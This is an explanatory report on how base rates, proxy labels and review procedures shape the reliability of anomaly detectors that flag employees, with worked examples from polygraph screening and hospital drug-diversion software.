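# Human Review of Error-Prone Anomaly Detectors That Affect People's Jobs

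## Why most alerts about rare events are false

An anomaly detector is a system that flags people, transactions or events that depart from an expected pattern. Hospitals use detectors on drug-cabinet records to look for staff who steal medicines, ride-hailing companies use them on trips to look for fraud by drivers, and banks use them on employees' messages to look for insider trading. Each flag is called an alert. Because detectors make mistakes, organisations commonly require a person to examine an alert before it has consequences, which is known as putting a human in the loop.

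When an alert names an employee as a possible thief, the reviewer has to judge how likely it is to be right. The detector's advertised accuracy is not enough to judge this. Accuracy figures describe how often the detector flags thieves and how often it correctly ignores innocent employees, but the share of alerts that are right also depends on how many people are in each group. If innocent employees outnumber thieves by a thousand to one, even a small error rate among the innocent can make most alerts false.

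### From accuracy to the chance that an alert is right

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, so a detector with a specificity of 84% wrongly flags 16% of innocent people. The base rate is the share of monitored people who are real cases. The reviewer needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct.

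PPV follows from the other three by counting. Take N employees, and write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. Of the N × b guilty employees, the detector flags s × N × b. Of the N × (1 − b) innocent ones, it flags (1 − c) × N × (1 − b). Divide the correct alerts by all the alerts, and N cancels:

PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, applied to an alert. The rule is easier to use in one's head when written with odds: the odds of guilt after the alert equal the odds before it multiplied by s/(1 − c). If the odds start at 1 to 999, an alert that multiplies them by five raises them to 5 to 999. The alert is real evidence, but guilt is still very unlikely.

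### The polygraph example

The best worked example comes from polygraph testing. A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used it to look for spies among the staff of its nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what would happen at two settings of the test if 10 of 10,000 such employees were spies. It gives the results as counts of people, from which the percentages below are calculated.

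| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare innocent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| Specificity | 84.0% | 99.6% |
| PPV | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first setting, 1,606 people fail, and all but 8 of them are loyal. A reviewer who opens one of their files has about a 1 in 200 chance of finding a spy. The stricter setting fails only 41 people, but 39 of them are innocent, and 8 of the 10 spies pass. It classifies 99.5% of the employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9% that a procedure would score by passing everybody.

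Even these figures are too favorable to the polygraph. The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, and thought real screening was very unlikely to reach it. All 57 studies it used to quantify accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, so examinees knew exactly what the questions were about. In a screening test, an employee asked whether they have "ever" revealed classified information may not know what counts as a yes. The National Research Council also cautioned that its results came from a simple statistical model, so the orders of magnitude are more reliable than the exact numbers.

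The low base rate is the main reason most of the alerts are false. If the same test, at the same first setting, were given to 10,000 criminal suspects of whom 5,000 were guilty, 4,800 people would fail, 4,000 of them guilty. PPV would rise from 0.5% to 83% with no change in the test. Now suppose the test still had to catch 8 spies among the 10,000 employees, but half of its alerts had to be correct. It could then produce only 8 false alarms, or about one for every 1,250 innocent people, compared with about one for every six at the actual setting.

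The Energy Department later stopped general polygraph screening of applicants and staff "without specific cause", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the number of employees covered fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms but does not by itself make any one alert more trustworthy. Requiring a specific cause can do that, because the base rate is higher among people against whom there is already some evidence.

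The committee acknowledged that screening might deter some spies and draw confessions from others. Those benefits come from people's belief in the test, and they don't help a reviewer decide whether a particular employee who failed has done anything wrong.

US agencies still use the polygraph for screening. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020) permits it for initial vetting, reinvestigation and continuous evaluation of people with clearances. In 2025 the homeland security secretary ordered that every polygraph the department gives include a question about unauthorised contact with the media and nonprofits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem Directs Polygraph Use to Target Homeland Security Leaks* (2025). In August 2026 investigators tested roughly 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff about leaks to journalists, as Loving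 reported in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026). By November the Justice Department was threatening its top officials with the test, as McHardy reported in *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (2026).

Leaking is probably far more common than spying, so a failed test in a leak hunt should identify a real leaker more often than 1 time in 200. Nobody can calculate how much more often without knowing how many of the people tested have leaked.

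### Further sources of error

A detector's specificity depends on what innocent people are doing, although it is a constant in the formula. A polygraph measures bodily arousal, which fear of a false accusation can cause as readily as lying can. Workplace software measures how far behaviour departs from a usual pattern, and most unusual behaviour has an innocent explanation.

*Teaching an Algorithm to Filter False Flags* (Mumtaz, 2026) is an internal auditor's account of false alerts at a company that ran shared kitchens for delivery orders. The first model flagged 47% of all transactions. Most of those it marked as suspicious came from Friday dinner rushes and weekend breakfasts, when the company did its best business. Reviewers needed local knowledge to clear such alerts, but that knowledge could also mislead them. When the system flagged a restaurant manager's cousin for ordering to as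 many as five addresses with three payment methods, operations staff vouched for him as a regular customer. He was one, but a pattern spanning several weeks showed that he was also repeatedly using discount codes meant for new customers.

The false alerts arose partly because the company had no stable "normal". The six months of training data included a big promotion, an expansion of the delivery zone and pandemic lockdowns. The team rebuilt the model with separate patterns for each weekday, time of day, location and length of customer relationship, and left out the promotional periods. Mumtaz reports that the false positive rate fell to 12%, then to 3% after six months of weekly reviews with operations and finance.

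Mumtaz does not say what the 3% is a percentage of. If it is the share of alerts that were false, the system was excellent. But it may be the share of innocent transactions that were flagged. In that case, on a day with 10,000 orders and 10 frauds, the system would raise about 300 false alarms, and at most 1 alert in 31 would be right. Anyone buying or reviewing a detector should ask which of these its "false positive rate" measures.

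An employee who moves to nights, covers for a sick colleague or takes over a difficult client will also differ from their own past pattern and from their colleagues. A detector trained before the change will flag them until somebody retrains it, and the reviewer may not recognize the alerts as false until somebody explains the change.

A third problem is repetition, because software may score every employee every day, while a polygraph is given only occasionally. Suppose the software has the same 0.39% false-alarm probability as the polygraph's stricter setting, and each day's error is independent of the others. Over 250 working days, about 62% of innocent employees would have at least one false alarm on file (1 − 0.9961²⁵⁰).

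In practice, a detector's errors are not independent, which can be worse for the individual. If a permanent night shift or an unusual caseload causes the false alarms, they will flag the same few people repeatedly. A reviewer who sees five alerts about one person may count them as five pieces of evidence, even though they share a cause and amount to only one. Independent confirmation requires a second source whose errors have a different cause, and another alert from the same software seldom meets that requirement.

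Scale makes the problem worse. In *Detecting Employee Misconduct and Malfeasance* (2018), Valkanas, Ipeirotis and colleagues describe a system that their firm, Detectica, built to monitor staff communications at banks. A large bank might have 250,000 employees and, they estimate, 100 million or more employee-days to score each year. That estimate looks a little high, since 250 working days per employee would give about 62 million. Even on the lower count, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 innocent employee-days would raise about 6,000 false alarms a year, or about 25 every working day.

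### When nobody can check the answer

These calculations require knowing the detector's sensitivity and specificity. Developers of credit-card fraud detectors can eventually estimate both because cardholders notice fraudulent charges and complain. Theft of medicines, insider trading and espionage do not come to light that way, so developers train or test detectors with a proxy label, a measurable substitute for an event they cannot observe. Common proxies are a confession, a dismissal or a reviewer's decision to escalate the case.

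The PPV can depend entirely on the choice of proxy. Energy Department officials told the National Research Council committee that among the first 2,000 people in their screening programme, 85 had shown a "significant response" and had then been cleared after admitting minor infractions, such as what examiners call "pillow talk". Some programme representatives took this as evidence of high accuracy, since all 85 had admitted something, which gives a PPV of 100%. But officials also said that the programme existed to find serious breaches, and by that standard all 85 were false alarms and the PPV was zero.

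The admissions would be weak evidence even if minor infractions were the target. Committee members heard repeatedly that almost everyone who has held a clearance has committed at least one. Examiners might have collected admissions from most of the other 1,915 if they had questioned them just as hard, but nobody tried. Checking only those who were flagged is called selective verification, and it leaves missed cases unknown.

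The polygraph table shows how badly selective verification can mislead. Suppose the agency uses the stricter setting, investigates everyone who fails, and correctly identifies every spy among them. It finds 2 spies among 41 people. Every spy it knows about failed the test, so the measured sensitivity is 100%. The true figure is 20%, because the other 8 spies passed and still work there. Randomly auditing people who passed could correct the estimate, but only 8 of those 9,959 people are spies, so an audit of 500 would find 0.4 spies on average.

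Machine learning inherits the problem from its training data. Valkanas and colleagues tested part of their system on alerts that an older, rule-based system had already raised, and counted an alert as correct if experts had thought it worth pursuing. This test showed that the new model ranked old alerts better, but it could not reveal misconduct that the old rules never flagged. For their network analysis, they used past escalation as the sign of a bad actor, while acknowledging that a particular escalation might turn out to be benign. They also note that when a bank catches fewer offenders, the offenders may have learned to hide or the surveillance may have deterred them, and more of the same data cannot show which.

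A reviewer can calculate an upper limit on PPV from a count of alerts and a rough estimate of how common the offence is, both of which most employers could produce. Correct alerts can never outnumber real cases, so PPV cannot exceed the base rate divided by the share of people flagged. The Energy Department's programme flagged 85 people in 2,000. If 1 employee in 1,000 were a serious violator, there would be 2 among the 2,000, and at most 2 of the 85 alerts, or 2.4%, could be correct, however good the test.

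### How sure to be before acting

A low PPV does not mean that an organisation should ignore its alerts. It depends on what the organisation proposes to do. Let p be the probability that the flagged person is guilty, C1 the harm of acting against an innocent person and C2 the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × C1, and not acting carries p × C2. Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

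act when p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The reasoning is ordinary decision theory, and legal scholars have argued for it as a standard of proof. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, would have judges minimise expected "justice costs", which yields a threshold of confidence for a finding of guilt. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, makes the case by comparison with medicine. A sensible doctor decides on treatment by asking how likely the illness is, how much the treatment would help the sick and how much it would harm the healthy, not by following a maxim about how many healthy patients may suffer side effects for each sick one left untreated.

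Valkanas and colleagues put the cost of reviewing and investigating one serious alert at a few hundred dollars. Suppose that it is $300, that an undetected offender would cost the employer $500,000, and that an open-ended suspension costs an innocent employee $50,000 in lost pay and damaged prospects. The threshold for looking at the employee's records is then 300/500,300, or about 0.06%, and the threshold for suspension is 50,000/550,000, or about 9%. An alert with the polygraph's PPV of 0.5% is well above the first threshold but only about one-eighteenth of the second. The stricter setting's PPV of 4.9% is also below the threshold for suspension.

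The conclusion holds even if the assumed base rate is off by a factor of ten. If 1 employee in 100 were guilty instead of 1 in 1,000, the PPV at the first setting would be 4.8%, still too low to justify suspension. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 0.05%, and even the records check would be only marginally justified.

An interim measure (whatever happens to a flagged person before the review ends) prevents only the harm a guilty person would do during the review, because the employer can check the records without suspending anybody. With a PPV of 0.5%, suspension passes the test only if it prevents about 200 times the harm of a wrongful suspension, here $10 million. Espionage might well cost that in total, but only the part that would occur during the review counts. If the $500,000 loss builds up evenly over a year and the review takes two weeks, suspension saves about $19,000. Even if two weeks'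 suspension costs an innocent employee just $5,000, the PPV needed to justify it is about 21%. A quick review therefore weakens the case for suspending people in the meantime. The case is stronger when the harm could be sudden and irreversible, though a narrower measure, such as withdrawing access to the most sensitive files, may prevent most of that harm at a much lower C1.

The dollar figures are invented, and a real employer would struggle to measure the real ones. The National Research Council committee declined to recommend a formal cost-benefit calculation for polygraph screening because the inputs were too uncertain and reasonable people disagree about how to weigh morale against a small extra chance of catching a saboteur. Its practical advice still matches the rule. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test when a more accurate follow-up exists, but the polygraph has no such follow-up.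 The committee concluded that if agencies screen at all, they should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate in detail and never as a basis for personnel action.

### Before the action, after it, or on appeal

Organisations tend to use the term "human review" for three different positions a reviewer can occupy. One is review before action, in which nothing happens to the employee until the reviewer has looked at the alert. A false alarm then takes some of the reviewer's time and some of the employee's privacy. US security-clearance policy follows this pattern on paper. The guidelines quoted in ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017) forbid adverse action based on an examiner's reading of the polygraph charts unless there is other significant information. How well this protects employees depends on how carefully reviewers look. They may defer to the machine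 (automation bias) or stop paying attention after a long run of false alarms (alarm fatigue).

In review after action, the employer suspends the person or cuts off their access first, and the reviewer then decides whether to undo it. Each day of waiting harms the employee, and the wait can be long. If each of the 1,606 people who failed the hypothetical polygraph needed two days of investigation, two full-time investigators would take more than six years to reach the last of them. The Central Intelligence Agency had a similar backlog, at one point several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. According to the National Research Council, a commission led by the former FBI director William Webster found that the officers concerned were in "practical suspension", sometimes for years. An organisation can thus drift from review before action into review after action without deciding to, by withholding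 assignments from people whose cases are still open.

An appeal comes later still, after the organisation has made its decision, and the employee has to start it. The burden of proof shifts from the investigator to the employee, who must find evidence that no theft took place, often without access to the records that led to the alert. Employees who lack the money, time or confidence to appeal get no review. Their alerts stay recorded as correct, and if the employer later retrains the detector on its own decisions, those records become proxy labels for guilt.

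## Hospital software that flags staff for stealing drugs

Nurses, anaesthetists and pharmacists handle fentanyl, morphine and other addictive medicines, and some take the drugs for themselves, which hospitals call drug diversion. A thief may pocket the unused part of a dose, chart a dose the patient never received, or refill a syringe with water. Patients then go without pain relief, and a thief who shares a needle with them can infect them. US health authorities have linked diversion to at least 13 disease outbreaks since 1985, with more than 200 infections, mostly hepatitis C, according to CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*.

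Hospital staff used to look for missing drugs by comparing records by hand. Software now does most of that work, and two products dominate the US market. Bluesight, which makes ControlCheck, reports that more than 1,500 hospitals use it (*2025 Diversion Trends Report*, 2025). The other product is Sentri7, from the Dutch company Wolters Kluwer. About 700 hospitals use Sentri7's clinical surveillance programs, which can include the diversion software. Liu, Grothusen and Falk note in *Perioperative Opioid Usage Monitoring and Waste* (2024) that this software began as Flowlytics, made by Invistics, and became part of Sentri7 in June 2023. The best-known study of diversion software tested Flowlytics.

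### From the drug cabinet to a risk score

Many hospital wards keep controlled drugs in an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked machine that records who took what and when. The cabinet doesn't record whether the drug reached the patient, so the software has to combine the cabinet's data with other records. Knight, May and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, combined data from up to five sources: the cabinets, electronic patient records, the central pharmacy's inventory, wholesalers' deliveries and the employee time clock.

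Joining records from the different systems is hard because the same drug can have a different identification number in each, and a nurse may appear under her married name in one and her maiden name in another. A bad match can make doses handled by an honest nurse appear to be missing.

Once the records match, the software follows each dose. Suppose a nurse takes out 100 micrograms of fentanyl, charts 50 as given and discards 25 in front of a witness, which hospitals call "wasting". The remaining 25 micrograms are missing. The same kind of comparison can reveal drugs lost between delivery and the pharmacy, a withdrawal by someone who had already clocked out, or heavy dispensing to patients who reported little pain. Wolters Kluwer (2024) also describes adding data from infusion pumps, which staff would otherwise have to check laboriously by hand.

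The software then converts each transaction into a set of warning signs. The table lists some that Knight and colleagues tested and adds an ordinary explanation for each.

| Warning sign | How theft could cause it | How honest work could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose charted or wasted more than 4 hours after withdrawal | The delay gave time to tamper with the drug or swap it | A busy nurse did the charting at the end of the shift |
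| Part of the dose missing from the records | The nurse kept the rest | The nurse entered the wrong amount |
| Full dose wasted | The nurse kept the drug and discarded something else | The patient refused it |
| Several doses wasted at once | The nurse falsified the waste records | No witness was free until then |
| Drug handed to a colleague | The gap in custody allowed a substitution | The shift changed |

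A machine-learning model combines the signs into a risk score for the transaction. The hospital's investigators see which transactions and clinicians the software marked as high risk, and can compare a nurse with others on the same unit. A Wolters Kluwer executive told KFF Health News that Sentri7 monitors about 60 "attributions of risk".

Investigators audit the flagged records, decide whether each alert was right and enter their decisions, which the developers use to train the model further. This process checks only flagged records and uses the investigator's decision as a stand-in for whether theft occurred, although Knight and colleagues describe it as external validation of the model's accuracy. If an investigator wrongly concludes that a nurse is stealing, the model learns to flag similar nurses.

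The operating room is particularly difficult. Anaesthetists draw up drugs quickly, give part of a vial and discard the rest, and they often chart while doing something else. One study found discrepancies in 15% of anaesthesia records, according to the review *Prevention of drug diversion and substance use disorders among anesthesiologists*. In the article that CBS News republished, Jacob Smith, the pharmacist in charge of drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, told KFF Health News that in his experience the software works well in emergency rooms and intensive care but less well in operating rooms. (Sentri7's apparent failure at Erlanger hospital in Tennessee, where a nurse anaesthetist stole leftover fentanyl for months, fits that description.)

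### Comparing staff with their colleagues

Before machine learning, hospitals relied on daily lists of discrepancies and monthly reports of unusual drug use. A typical monthly report compares each person with their peers and lists anyone more than some number of standard deviations above the average. (The standard deviation measures how widely a group's figures are spread.)

Richard Epstein and colleagues at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia tried to find out which figures were worth comparing. They searched two known cases of diversion in anaesthesia for signs that could have exposed it sooner. According to the review *Prevention of drug diversion and substance use disorders among anesthesiologists*, transactions after the anaesthetic had ended, or at cabinets away from the patient, pointed to diversion, but high opioid use, high wastage and transactions on cancelled cases did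 not. Two cases are far too few to settle the matter, but the finding raises doubts about any report that ranks staff by how much they use or waste. It also raises doubts about full-dose wasting, which Liu and colleagues describe as one of the main patterns Flowlytics looks for.

Epstein's group then ran a monthly screen in their own department and described four years of using it. The screen counted each person's "atypical transactions", such as withdrawing drugs for a patient who had already left the operating room. If someone's count was more than two standard deviations from the mean, a reviewer read the records. The journal's press release, Newswise's *Data from Drug-Dispensing Carts Can Lead to Identification of Drug Abusers* (2011), reports that the screen flagged two people nobody had suspected, both of whom eventually admitted diverting drugs. A third person had a high rate because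 of careless record-keeping and received counselling.

The release counts only the alerts that a quick look at the records could not explain, so it calls this third person the only false positive, which would put the PPV at two out of three. If the monthly counts followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of staff would be more than two standard deviations above average every month, whether or not anyone was stealing. A department of 100 people would then have about 27 alerts a year and 109 over the four years. On those assumptions, only a few percent of the raw alerts pointed to a thief, and the reviewer's quick look cleared nearly all the rest.

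This kind of threshold flags somebody even in a department with no thieves. It can also miss thieves on a small unit where several people are stealing, because they raise the average. Epstein and colleagues warned that the screen "should not be used as the sole indicator for an intervention" and recommended a graded response based on the evidence from a formal investigation.

### What the 96% figures measure

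Knight and colleagues tried to improve on such reports using data from 10 hospitals in four health systems. In their abstract, they report that the model had a sensitivity of 96.6%, a specificity of 95.9% and an accuracy of 96.3%. These figures measure how well the model classifies transactions, not how well it identifies thieves, and they were calculated without any confirmed thefts.

Developers need examples already labelled as high or low risk to train such a model. The team first asked experienced investigators to rank the warning signs and labelled transactions accordingly. The model did very well, but the team attributed this largely to confirmation bias and to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data. They then switched to a simple rule that counted transactions in the 98th percentile as high risk. The 96.6% is therefore the share of these top-2% transactions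 that the model recognised. A model that reproduced the rule perfectly could still be poor at finding theft, because the rule itself might be.

The test sample also had a much larger share of high-risk transactions than a hospital's ordinary data. These transactions are rare by definition, so the team oversampled them to give the model more to learn from. Overall accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of high-risk and low-risk transactions. The published accuracy of 96.3% lies between those two rates, 95.9% and 96.6%, which suggests that very roughly half of the test transactions were high risk. In ordinary data, where 2% are, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 32%, so about two in three alerts would be wrong even by the team's own rule.

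Later accounts repeat the study's accuracy figures without its caveats. Wolters Kluwer (2022) advertises "an astounding 96.3% accuracy rate" for the software, and Liu and colleagues repeat that the method has shown more than 95% accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, without saying that it was tested against a proxy label. According to POLITICO's *Drugs stolen from hospitals remains a stubborn problem*, several industry leaders said the study helped speed the adoption of machine-learning surveillance across the country.

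Knight was the chief executive of Invistics, and May, the second author, also worked there. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse supported the company with more than $2.1 million in grants. The authors therefore had an obvious interest in a good result, but they openly state the study's main limitation, that they tested "sensitivity, not specificity", and promise further research to reduce the number of alerts and measure false positives.

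### Were the 22 thieves really caught early?

The second half of the study used real cases of theft. Hospitals in three of the four systems supplied a list of 22 nurses whose diversion they had already confirmed. Without knowing who the 22 were, the researchers ran the model over 8 to 24 months of past records, covering 27.9 million transactions by about 20,800 clinicians. The model flagged all 22 nurses. Its first high-risk alert came a median of 74 days, and a mean of 160 days, before the hospital began to investigate.

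The model's perfect score on the 22 nurses is very weak evidence that it can identify theft, because it would also have flagged practically every innocent nurse with an average workload. The average clinician in the data made about 1,340 transactions. If the model flagged 2% of transactions, in line with the rule used to train it, that clinician would have had about 27 alerts. (The paper does not report the share that it actually flagged. At the published error rates it would be nearer 6%, or about 80 alerts per clinician.) Even if the software picked its 2% at random, the chance that someone with 1,340 transactions would have no alerts is less than one in 500 billion.

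Random flagging would also produce early alerts. At Piedmont Healthcare, which supplied nine of the cases, the average clinician made nearly four transactions a day. If 2% of transactions were flagged at random, a clinician's first alert would come after 50 transactions on average, or about two weeks. If all nine nurses had worked at Piedmont at this pace since the data began in January 2015, random flagging would have produced first alerts a median of about 520 days ahead of the hospital's investigators, compared with 291 days for the model.

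The test rewards a detector for flagging more people, whether or not it flags the right ones, but the model could still be useful. Two of the Piedmont nurses had no alert until October 2016 and April 2017, long after a random process would have flagged them. If they had worked there all along, the model must have been fairly selective, and perhaps responded to a real change in their behaviour. Knight and colleagues do not give starting dates, though, and if the hospital had only just hired these nurses, the late alerts are not evidence for the model. However, four of the nine first alerts fall within the first three weeks of the data, as one would expect if alerts were common.

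The researchers could have run a much better test with the same records. They could have compared each thief with colleagues who worked on the same unit in the same months, and counted how many had at least as many alerts or scores at least as high. An investigator would have good reason to start at the top of the list if the thief usually ranked first out of 50, but the software would be of little help if the thief usually ranked twentieth.

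The 22 cases would still be a problem because the hospitals' existing methods had found all of them. A thief who avoids those methods might also avoid the model, and hospitals would buy the model mainly to catch such thieves.

The time saved on investigations may matter more to the people flagged than the more prominent results do. Investigators estimated that checking a clinician's cabinet and patient records used to take 4 to 20 hours, and that it took 10 to 30 minutes with the combined data. If these estimates are even roughly right, a hospital has time to check the records behind an alert before it takes any action against the nurse.

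### Nobody knows how many staff steal drugs

A hospital needs the base rate of diversion to calculate PPV from sensitivity and specificity, but nobody has a good estimate of it. Charlie Cichon, the head of the National Association of Drug Diversion Investigators, said in InvestigateWest's *Oregon patients needed fentanyl but got tap water*, "There's no national database that collects this information that you can find."

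Published estimates of how many staff steal drugs vary widely. The 22 known thieves came from health systems with 11,541 nurses in total, a rate of 0.19%. That is surely too low, because it leaves out thieves the hospitals didn't catch. *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals*, a letter from researchers who studied an anaesthesia drug cabinet in San Francisco, cites a range of 1% to 8%. CBS News quotes an estimate from the nonprofit Healthcare Diversion Network of up to 15% of healthcare workers.

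Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The 15% refers to people who divert "at least once", apparently at any time in their careers, whereas a detector analyzes data from a particular period. If 15% of nurses each stole drugs in just one year of a 30-year career, about 0.5% would be stealing in any given year.

People sometimes quote addiction rates as if they were theft rates. In a set of slides, the hospital association NCHA (2018) estimates that 15% of pharmacists, 10% of nurses and 8% of physicians struggle with alcohol or drug dependency. Knight and colleagues say that roughly 10% of US healthcare workers abuse controlled substances, about the same as the general population. Many of these people drink, or get their drugs outside the hospital. Epstein's group used its system to check two colleagues who were taking recreational drugs outside work, and found no evidence that either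 was stealing from the hospital.

The results depend heavily on the base rate chosen. The table applies the published figures of 96.6% and 95.9% to 10,000 nurses, although those figures do not apply to people.

| Assumed base rate | Where it comes from | Thieves flagged | Innocent nurses flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | Known cases in Knight and colleagues | 18 | 409 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 15% over a 30-year career, one year each | 48 | 408 | 11% |
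| 1% | Low end of the range in the San Francisco letter | 97 | 406 | 19% |
| 8% | High end of the same range | 773 | 377 | 67% |
| 15% | Healthcare Diversion Network, read as a current rate | 1,449 | 349 | 81% |

The number of innocent nurses flagged hardly changes from the top row to the bottom, because most nurses are innocent in every row. A hospital that adopts a high estimate of theft becomes more willing to believe the alerts, but it still flags just as many innocent nurses.

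### What investigations find

Hospitals can avoid some of this guesswork by investigating alerts and counting how many are confirmed. The largest recent figures come from Bluesight, which analysed more than 266 million transactions at 1,159 hospitals between September 2018 and December 2024. About 6% of the transactions, or 16 million, had a "variance", a mismatch between the amounts recorded. The company began recording the reasons for variances in late 2023. About half were due to incorrect entries, such as a wrong amount or the wrong patient, and most of the rest to late or missing ones. The hospitals opened about 33,000 investigations and confirmed 1,517 cases of diversion. That is roughly one confirmed case for every 10,500 variances, so a single mismatch in a nurse's records is almost no evidence of theft.

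Hospitals usually open an investigation after staff have tried to explain the mismatch or noticed other unusual activity. Even so, most investigations end without a confirmed theft. The percentages below exclude cases still open at the end of 2024.

| Reason for the investigation | Investigations | Confirmed as diversion | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software data | 17,466 | 5% | 63 days |
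| Routine review, with no specific trigger | 13,879 | 2% | 35 days |
| Report by a patient or colleague | 1,329 | 30% | 77 days |
| Report by the person concerned | 318 | 9% | 53 days |

The 5% is the nearest thing to a current PPV for this kind of software, and it comes from the vendor, which has no reason to make it look low. It could be too low, because an investigation that ends without proof may have cleared a guilty person. It could also be too high. Bluesight treats a case as confirmed if the hospital formally reported it as diversion or disciplined the employee after an internal investigation, so the count includes any innocent people whom hospitals punished by mistake.

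If hospitals choose people for routine reviews more or less at random, the 2% is a rough estimate of how often an investigation finds diversion when there is no particular evidence against the person. Going from 2% to 5% multiplies the odds of guilt by about 2.6. If the rates that Knight and colleagues published applied to people, they would multiply the odds by about 24. The two figures concern different products, and hospitals may aim their routine reviews at staff who handle the most opioids, which would make the software look weaker than it is, but the gap is still very large.

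A report from a patient or colleague is far stronger evidence than an alert. People presumably speak up only when they have seen something fairly serious, such as a nurse who can barely stay awake. They can be malicious or mistaken, but their mistakes seldom share a cause with charting errors, so a colleague's observation can independently confirm an alert.

Under the invented costs used earlier for an employee suspected of theft, a 5% chance of guilt is well above the threshold of about 0.06% that justifies checking the records, but below the 9% needed for an open-ended suspension.

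Bluesight's figures still don't include an honest nurse's chance of coming under suspicion in a given year, which is the number that matters most to that nurse. A hospital could calculate it from the number of staff it monitors, the number it flagged at least once and the number it later cleared. It already has most of these numbers but is not required to publish them. According to CBS News, US healthcare facilities do not have to disclose their use of such software or report its malfunctions to anyone.

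## From alert to accusation in a hospital

US hospitals have no single procedure for when software flags a nurse, but published guides describe similar steps. Wolters Kluwer's *Key stages of drug diversion investigations* (2026) divides the process into discovery, initial investigation, interview and adjudication, which the table breaks down further. The order can change, since a hospital may test a nurse who seems drugged at work and remove them from patient care on the same day.

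| Step | Who usually decides | New evidence | What an innocent nurse can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record check | Pharmacy or diversion staff | Cabinet log compared with patient charts | Some privacy |
| Peer comparison | Pharmacy or diversion staff | Her figures beside those of her unit | Some privacy |
| Talk with the manager | Nurse manager | Her explanation and conditions on the unit | Her manager's trust |
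| Interview | Diversion team | Her answers and any admission | Reputation, and possibly the job |
| Drug test | Hospital, under its testing policy | Signs of recent drug use | Privacy and reputation |
| Suspension | Hospital managers | None | Work, drug access and perhaps pay |
| Outside report | Hospital, then the authorities | Findings of an outside inquiry | Her licence and career |

The main professional guidance is the current edition of *ASHP Guidelines on Preventing Diversion of Controlled Substances* (Clark, Fera and Fortier, 2022), from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP). It strongly recommends monitoring software with advanced analytics, according to Wolters Kluwer, which sells such software.

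### Who reads the alerts

Most hospitals have very few people monitoring drug diversion. In Bluesight's survey of 159 pharmacy professionals, 25% said their facility had nobody doing this full time, 40% had one or two people and 21% had three to five. *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices* (Bastow, Borrelli and colleagues, 2024) found that 71.2% of 66 respondents had a dedicated surveillance team. Its respondents were recruited through the mailing list of a diversion-prevention association, and only 14% of the association's members gave usable answers, so the share of all hospitals with such a team is probably lower. According to HealthLeaders, the Mayo Clinic's response team has one full-time coordinator, a pharmacist or pharmacy technician who also runs educational campaigns.

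These people have little time for each record. The average hospital in Bluesight's data had about 5,700 variances (mismatched amounts) in the last quarter of 2024, and 70% of hospitals said they spent less than 10 hours a week resolving them. Hospitals had not yet looked at 29% of all variances. If an average hospital reviewed the other 71% in 10 hours a week, it would spend less than two minutes on each variance. Smaller hospitals have fewer variances, and the 10 hours may leave out time that unit managers spend, but few variances can be getting a careful reading. Terri Vidals, a consultant who sells help with such programmes, warns that the software becomes "an expensive alert queue" without trained investigators.

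Wolters Kluwer advises short-staffed hospitals to start with the two people in each unit who have the most activity and the highest scores. This saves time, but the hospital will always have two suspects per unit, even in units with no thieves. Suppose each unit has 50 nurses and 1 nurse in 100 is stealing. Every two units would then have one thief on average, but the hospital would review four people. Even if the software always ranked thieves first, about three in four of the people reviewed would be innocent.

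The investigator also sees the score before reading the records. They may interpret a late chart entry by the unit's highest scorer as concealment but attribute the same entry by a colleague to a busy shift. A second reviewer could read both people's entries without knowing the scores, but the Wolters Kluwer guide does not suggest this.

A low score does not necessarily clear an employee either. The guide gives the example of "Jeff", a fictional, well-liked employee with a low score. The investigator becomes suspicious because Jeff has 20 unexplained full-dose waste alerts, takes out slightly more fentanyl and midazolam than his colleagues, often departs from best practice and has recently had knee surgery. The waste alerts are a good reason to ask Jeff for an explanation, but the knee surgery is much weaker evidence, because most people who have surgery do not steal drugs.

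### Charting errors and unusual colleagues

The pharmacy usually checks the records. It was largely responsible for this in the hospitals that Knight and colleagues studied, although most of the thefts occurred in nursing, anaesthesia and other departments. In *Investigating Institutional Drug Diversion*, Kimberly New (2015) advises investigators to compare the cabinet log with the recorded doses and their timing, pain scores, vital signs and the patient's earlier need for painkillers. New considers it a strong sign of theft if a nurse regularly charts doses before taking them from the cabinet.

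These clinical details can separate theft from careless charting better than the amounts can. After review, hospitals in Bluesight's data still could not reconcile about 8% of variances, roughly 1.3 million. They confirmed 1,517 cases of diversion, about one for every 840 unexplained variances. One thief can cause many variances, so the share due to theft is higher than 1 in 840, but an unexplained variance is still weak evidence of theft.

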